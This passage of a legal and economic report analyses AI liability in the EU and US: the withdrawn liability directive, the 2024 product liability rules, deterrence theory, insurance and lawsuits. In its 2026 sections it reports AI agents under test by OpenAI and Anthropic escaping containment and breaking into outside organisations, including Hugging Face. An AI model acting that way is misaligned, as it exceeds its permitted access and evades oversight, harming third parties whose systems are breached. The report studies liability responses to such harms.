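Critics who wanted more protection for victims objected that the proposal still based liability on fault. The Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit that works on AI governance, argued that it underestimated how hard it is for claimants to prove a case involving an opaque AI system. Carelessness in building a model can be as hard to prove as its effect on the output, but the presumption helped claimants only with the effect.

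Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, which was in charge of the proposal, commissioned a second impact assessment from the legal scholar Philipp Hacker. *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (Hacker, 2024) found that the Commission had not explored all the policy options and had cut short its analysis of the costs and benefits of strict liability. The study discussed combining fault-based and strict liability. It also proposed extending the rules to general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots, and recommended replacing the directive with a regulation on all software. Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* reported that, according to the study, the directive would still be useful for covering harms that product liability omits, such as discrimination.

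Technology companies made the opposite complaint, that the EU did not need the directive at all because the revised product liability rules already dealt with the problem. According to LexBlog, many governments also doubted that it was needed. Sasdelli, in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, described diplomats as indifferent to the proposal from the start.

This second complaint is persuasive for people injured by a defective AI product, since the 2024 Directive offers them disclosure and presumptions without requiring proof of fault. It fails for the job applicant and for any company that suffers damage, because neither the 2024 Directive nor the AI Act compensates them. The proposal targeted a real gap, but the first group of critics had good reason to doubt that it would have closed much of that gap.

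### How the proposal ended

Parliament and the national governments set the proposal aside while they negotiated the AI Act. In July 2024 the Commission sent them a version adapted to the final Act, but Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee remained divided. In January 2025 its lead negotiator, the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss, argued that one set of rules would be simpler for companies than 27 national ones. Stieffatre reported in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* that Voss was willing to consider dropping the text if it could not be made to add value.

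The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Kroet's *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* reported that Voss called this a strategic mistake that would leave AI liability to a patchwork of national laws and benefit only large technology companies. Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič replied that the Commission might keep the proposal if Parliament and the governments committed to working on it seriously. Parliament was divided. In May its Internal Market Committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejecting it, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the file.

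In July 2025 Parliament published a study, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), that returned to the position of 2020. It recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator answerable to the victim. The study ranked this first of four options, ahead of a new fault-based rule written specifically for high-risk AI. It ranked withdrawal third, because member states would then pass conflicting laws, and adopting the Commission's text unchanged last. Bertolini expected courts to avoid that text in favour of national strict liability rules that helped victims more. Adopting it would therefore lead to the same fragmentation and also make a better law harder to pass later.

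The Commission confirmed the withdrawal that same month and published it in the Official Journal on 6 October. Parliament could still have challenged the decision in court, but on 3 December its Legal Affairs Committee voted overwhelmingly against doing so. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, attributed the vote to solid opposition from the centre-right and to progressive members who did not want to endanger another lawsuit.

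The documented reasons for the withdrawal are the lack of agreement and the Commission's campaign to simplify EU law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, added that member states would have applied the directive in different ways. Some supporters blamed lobbying by the technology industry, and others suspected American pressure. The announcement followed a Paris summit where the US Vice President, JD Vance, had criticised European AI regulation. Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat in the European Parliament, pointed out that Vance had also met the Commission's President, Ursula von der Leyen, there. Kroet reported in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* that Wölken had asked for the Commission's documents, received no answer and sued for them.

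Wölken himself spoke of rumours, which the documents might confirm or dispel. The evidence for American influence is the timing of the withdrawal, but the proposal had made no significant progress in more than two years before the summit. Verfassungsblog said that American opposition may have played a part but noted that the proposal's prospects had already been poor.

### The 2026 incidents and the new debate

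Calls for liability rules were renewed in 2026, which *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) linked to intrusions on outside organisations by AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing. The Commission used its powers under the AI Act to ask both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

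Members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to revive the directive in parliamentary question E-10-2026-003743, and the subject came up again in a plenary debate on 22 October. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a split within the majority that supports von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, wanted the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the Swedish centre-right, answered that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and that Europe needed less regulation.

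Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council", which represents the national governments, and had not expected an agreement soon. He added that the AI Act and the 2024 Directive already covered certain aspects of liability. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, contrasted this with the view of Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's negotiators, that fines can punish a company without compensating anyone it has harmed.

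Support for new rules has also come from the industry. Politico reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Stanciuc notes that Altman did so after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

### What the victims of such an incident could claim

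Síkela's answer is of little use to a company whose systems an AI agent has broken into. Article 5 of the 2024 Directive gives a right to compensation only to natural persons, so the company cannot use it to recover its repair costs or lost business. One of its customers might have a claim if the agent destroyed their personal files, but not if it only copied them.

That customer would also have to overcome Article 11, under which a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A product is put into service when it is first used in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, before being placed on the market. A developer could argue that a test is not commercial use, and that a model running on American servers is not in use in the EU. The customer could reply that testing is part of a commercial developer's business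 and that the agent was active on European computers.

The customer has some support from an older case, *Veedfald* (2001). The Court of Justice held that a fluid had been put into circulation when staff at a Danish hospital used it to prepare a kidney for transplant, although it had never left the control of the public authority that made it. But the hospital was treating a patient, whereas a developer testing a model serves nobody outside the company. The developer probably has the better argument if the model has never left the laboratory, and a much weaker one if the agent ran on a model that was already on sale.

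Reviving the 2022 proposal unchanged would not help much. It would have let companies claim compensation, but they would still have had to prove that the developer was careless, and the best evidence of carelessness is in the developer's test records. Article 3 would have given access to records only for high-risk systems, and an experimental general-purpose model would probably not have counted as one. The presumption in Article 4 would have addressed the easier question of whether poor containment had let the agent escape.

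Parliament's 2020 draft suits these cases better. It did not require the system to be on the market, it protected companies' property, and it required operators to prove they had taken care, even for AI outside the high-risk list. Without such a law, fault-based claims over AI fall under national tort law, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted in January 2026, and the company would generally have to prove that the developer was negligent.

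## Can liability make AI safer? The arguments and the evidence

Liability compensates victims and can also deter harm, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. A company that releases an AI system collects the revenue, while its customers and people who never chose to use the system bear part of the risk. If the company has to pay for the harm, it will weigh the cost of another month of testing against the damages that testing might avoid.

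Supporters of liability add that a developer usually knows more than a regulator about its own test results, near misses and cheap fixes. Having to pay for harm gives the developer a reason to act on that knowledge without waiting for instructions. Liability also covers dangers that no rule-maker foresaw, such as agents that leave a test environment and break into another company's servers. The development-risks defence in EU law removes part of this last advantage.

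The economist Steven Shavell made the standard comparison with regulation. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which of the two works better:

- whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk;
- whether companies could pay in full for the harm;
- whether they would face a lawsuit for it;
- what each system costs to run.

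Liability works well where companies know more about their risks than regulators do. It also tends to be cheaper, since courts examine only conduct that has caused harm, while regulators have to check companies that may never cause any. Regulation works better where companies could not pay for the harm they cause or would probably escape a lawsuit. For advanced AI these factors conflict, because developers know the most about their systems, but the damage from the worst accidents could exceed their assets and be hard to trace to them. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) found that using both is generally best, since regulators have incomplete information and companies expect to pay for less than the full harm they cause.

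### A worked example

Suppose a developer can spend €5 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a €1 billion accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected harm, the probability multiplied by the loss, falls from €20 million to €10 million. The precaution is worth taking, and a developer that can pay for the whole loss will take it, because it cuts expected damages by €10 million.

A developer with assets of €300 million cannot lose more than that, whatever a court awards. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. The precaution costs €5 million but reduces this developer's expected payments by only €3 million, from €6 million to €3 million. In this example, the precaution saves a developer money only if its assets exceed €500 million. The 2024 Directive's ban on national liability caps makes no difference to a company below that level.

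A rich company can also have too little incentive to take care, either because many victims never sue successfully or because the law does not cover their losses. The fourth row of the table assumes that 60 per cent of the harm is business losses, which the 2024 Directive does not cover.

| Developer's situation | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it | Saving | Worth €5m to the developer? |
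|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full | €20m | €10m | €10m | Yes |
| Has only €300m | €6m | €3m | €3m | No |
| Can pay, but victims recover only 40% of their losses | €8m | €4m | €4m | No |
| Can pay, but 60% of the harm is business loss | €8m | €4m | €4m | No |
| Has €300m and full insurance, with a premium that reflects the precaution | €20m | €10m | €10m | Yes |
| Has €300m and full insurance, with a flat premium | €20m | €20m | Nothing | No |

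The last two rows show how compulsory insurance could restore the incentive, and how it could fail. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a policy covering the whole €1 billion will be about €10 million cheaper if the insurer can see that the developer has taken the precaution. Cover of slightly more than €200 million, on top of the developer's own €300 million, would be enough to restore the incentive. But if the insurer cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, it charges both the same. Full insurance then leaves the developer with less incentive than no insurance, because its own €300 million is no longer at stake.

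Compulsory insurance also fails if no insurer will sell the cover, because the requirement then amounts to a ban. The 2024 Directive, unlike Parliament's 2020 draft, does not require insurance.

### Weil's proposal for catastrophic risk

The shortfall is largest for disasters that would bankrupt any company or leave no court to sue in. The American law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of that article, American law falls short because it requires provable negligence and tightly limits punitive damages (sums awarded beyond the victim's loss).

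Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) lists three parts of Weil's remedy: strict liability, insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil bases the strict liability on an old rule for abnormally dangerous activities. Under this rule, someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger pays for any resulting injuries, however careful they were. Unlike EU product liability, the rule does not require a defect.

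The punitive damages are meant to charge a developer for a catastrophe before it happens, when the same risk causes a smaller accident. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and does €10 million of damage to a hospital, and the evidence shows that the test also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a €1 trillion disaster. That is an expected loss of €100 million, which no victim could collect. If such a test had a 50 per cent chance of ending in a lawsuit like the hospital's, the court would add €200 million to the award. Before running the test, a developer would then face an expected penalty of €100 million, equal to the expected loss it was imposing on everyone else.

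To calculate the award, a court would have to estimate the two probabilities, but nobody has reliable figures for the chance of an AI catastrophe. A tenfold error in the estimate means a tenfold error in the award. The penalty also deters only up to the amount the developer and its insurer can pay, so the third part of Weil's plan works only if the second does.

Another difficulty is that a catastrophe may come without a smaller accident before it. Even if there are warnings, developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger risk. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the reply to this objection accepts the danger and proposes basing punitive damages on how closely the two risks are correlated. A developer would then pay most when preventing the small accident would also have made the catastrophe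 less likely. This is a sensible correction, but the court would have to estimate a third quantity.

Slow courts also weaken deterrence, though less than critics tend to assume, because a developer responds to the payment it expects, not to when it pays. In the worked example, a company with a discount rate of 10 per cent a year would value €10 million of damages due in eight years at about €4.7 million, just below the cost of the precaution. Interest on the award could make up the difference.

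Three other specialists, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, see liability as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be central because it directly addresses the core problem, that developers create risks for others. On Shavell's analysis, the three have the better case for the very largest risks, where developers are least able to pay for the harm. Weil's case is stronger for serious accidents that a large developer could survive financially. In Europe, his proposal would also need new legislation, because the 2024 Directive provides only for compensation and most European legal systems are hostile to punitive damages.

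### What insurers have done

Insurers have so far moved both towards covering AI risks and towards excluding them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market, prepared optional clauses, for use from January 2026, that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a failure in one AI system that caused thousands of losses at once.

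Other insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed with the start-up Armilla, that pays for losses when a chatbot or other AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This is close to what the theory requires, because the insurer examines the system before setting a price. But the policy covers ordinary malfunctions at businesses that use AI, and developers face much larger claims. The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower.

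An insurance exclusion can still deter, because it leaves the loss with the company. It may even give a developer with large assets a stronger incentive to take care. But a small developer loses the insurer, the only party with both the money to pay and a reason to check the developer's safeguards.

### The sceptics' case

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubt that liability is worth its cost for many widely sold products. They argue that the makers of these products already face pressure from safety regulators and from customers, who stop buying what they hear is dangerous. The safety benefit of liability is only what it adds to these pressures, and studies of several widely sold products found no measurable addition. Compensation is also only a partial benefit where victims have insurance. Against these benefits, each dollar that reaches an American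 victim costs more than a dollar in legal expenses.

How far Polinsky and Shavell's argument applies to AI depends on who is hurt. A popular chatbot resembles the products they had in mind, because it has many users and journalists report its failures. But users cannot easily judge a model's rare faults, and safety regulation is weaker than for drugs or cars, especially now that the EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. Polinsky and Shavell also accept that the case for liability is stronger when the victims are not the company's customers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, because they cannot punish the company by buying elsewhere. The same is true of people harmed by an escaped AI agent. The 2024 Directive protects these people as well as customers, but it does not cover companies that are hacked.

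Their cost argument is also weaker in Europe. They estimated that claimants filed about 79,000 product liability cases in American courts in 2006, whereas the 2018 evaluation found only 798 across the EU in seventeen years. That gap is far too large for missing records to explain. With so few claims, legal expenses are lower, and the deterrent effect is presumably weaker too.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in the same journal to Polinsky and Shavell's article. Their wider theory of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, holds that lawsuits let victims hold the person who wronged them to account, as well as setting incentives. Polinsky and Shavell had deliberately left fairness out of their calculation. If fairness counts, a liability system can be worth having even where it makes no product safer, but this does not support the case for liability as a safety measure.

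Some critics worry more that liability will discourage innovation. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue that because courts make mistakes, companies cannot predict their decisions, and some abandon useful projects. They propose setting safety standards in advance and reducing penalties for companies that comply, or in some situations exempting them from liability. EU law does not go that far, since a product that complies with the AI Act can still be found defective.

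German industry objects to the 2024 Directive on similar grounds. The BDI, the country's main industry federation, complained in *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026) that including software, making claims easier to prove and ending liability caps would burden companies and invite abusive lawsuits. Small developers have most to fear from a lawsuit, because defending one costs them as much as it costs a large company. They are also the most likely to be judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages they owe. Exempting them would therefore give an advantage to the developers with the weakest reason to prevent a large accident.

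### Evidence from medical implants

The best evidence on liability and innovation comes from medicine. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had the money to pay. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants followed a similar course, and material suppliers began to withdraw from the whole implant market.

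Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect on US medical device patents applied for between 1985 and 1995. They compared implants with other medical devices before and after 1990, leaving out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those implants might themselves have reduced interest in them. Implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to the other devices. The two groups had not been diverging before 1990. Implant patenting by American companies also fell relative to that of foreign companies, which had easier access to foreign suppliers. This makes a general fall in demand for implants an unlikely explanation.

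Polymer patenting did not fall, even at DuPont, because implants were only a small part of the suppliers' business. The suppliers could drop implant makers as customers and lose little money, but the implant makers could not do without the materials. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. They did not subtract any benefit from fewer injuries, so we cannot conclude from their estimate that liability did more harm than good.

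A company that supplies a general-purpose AI model is in a position similar to DuPont's. Thousands of businesses may build the model into their products, which makes its developer a component maker under the 2024 Directive. If a small company that makes diagnostic software goes bankrupt, injured patients will seek compensation from the model's developer. The developer might then refuse medical customers, who bring in little of its revenue. Galasso and Luo named AI as a natural setting for this problem, because the harms are hard to predict and many of the companies that use the models are small.

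The comparison is imperfect, because DuPont sold an ordinary material and had little influence over how a jaw implant behaved, whereas a model's developer can often correct a dangerous tendency for all its customers at once. Copying the American exemption would remove the developer's incentive to make such corrections. EU law has a narrower defence for defects that come from the larger product's design, but it may not keep a supplier that is worried about lawsuits in the market, because the supplier must still pay lawyers to prove that the defence applies.

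Liability does not reduce innovation everywhere. Galasso and Luo describe two earlier studies, one of them their own, in which higher liability was associated with more research or patenting on average, partly because it creates demand for safer designs. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later paper by Galasso and Luo, found that lawsuits led both the defendants and their competitors to launch fewer devices of the same type, but did not reduce launches of other types or slow patenting. The Rosselli study had likewise found no clear damage to innovation in European countries without the development-risks defence. The evidence therefore points to the specific danger that a large supplier will abandon small customers in risky fields.

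### American lawsuits and bills

Lawsuits in the United States are now testing several of these arguments on AI companies, and many of them concern chatbots. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three new negligence suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for a woman to come off her seizure medicine. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a claim over a shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

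Such lawsuits seem to change companies' behaviour. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT within days of the *Raine* suit in August 2025. Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots that several families had sued, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations that November, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle a group of the cases. But the companies also faced bad publicity and pressure from regulators, which Polinsky and Shavell say provide most of the incentive to make products safe. The timing doesn't show which of these influences led to the changes, and the settled cases will produce no ruling on whether a chatbot's design caused a death.

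On 29 September 2026 the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the suit relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which may be hard if no employee intended the attack. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit. California also sued in November, and OpenAI responded that the state appeared to be singling it out (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Both cases are at an early stage.

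US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This liability is fault-based, but unlike the 2024 Directive it would apply to the hacking of a company. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm went further and recommended strict liability for deaths and serious injuries from AI-related cyber incidents, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Hawley's Republican colleagues mostly stressed competition with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

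A separate Senate draft relies mainly on regulation. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that it would impose a duty of care on developers to prevent catastrophic risks and involve the federal courts if the government wanted to block a release. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Depending on its wording, it could remove the California rule that the Hugging Face suit relies on. President Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI, according to 凤凰网's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026). Neither the draft nor the Hawley–Murphy bill had become law by the end of November.

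Two other bills would make it easier for victims to sue. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Dick Durbin in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objected that it would set American AI back. In the House, Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

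### Where the two sides part

The most basic disagreement between supporters and sceptics is whether the prospect of damages changes what developers do, beyond the effect of publicity and regulation. Comparing countries will not easily settle this, because developers tend to release the same model everywhere. Internal records, such as documents disclosed in the American lawsuits, would be better evidence. Supporters would have a strong argument if these showed companies delaying a release or paying for more tests because of legal risk, and sceptics would have one if legal risk led only to new disclaimers and terms of use.

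They also differ over insurance. Weil's plan assumes that insurers can tell safe developers from unsafe ones. That assumption would gain support if insurers charged developers less for passing an independent audit, particularly if those developers then had fewer accidents. It would be weakened if premiums stayed the same regardless of audit results, or if exclusions spread to developers' policies.

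The case for punitive damages depends on whether small accidents and catastrophes have common causes. Researchers could test part of this in controlled trials by checking whether the safeguards that reduce everyday incidents also reduce dangerous behaviour, such as a model trying to escape its test environment. If the safeguards do not, heavy penalties for small accidents would mostly protect against small accidents.

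The effect on innovation should become visible in Europe after 9 December 2026. The implant study suggests tracking whether developers keep supplying models to small companies in medicine and other risky fields, and comparing that supply with low-risk uses of the same models and with the same fields outside the EU. If developers withdraw only from risky uses in Europe, that would support the sceptics' fear. If supply instead stays stable and developers share the risk with their customers by contract, that would suggest the implant crisis is a poor guide to AI.
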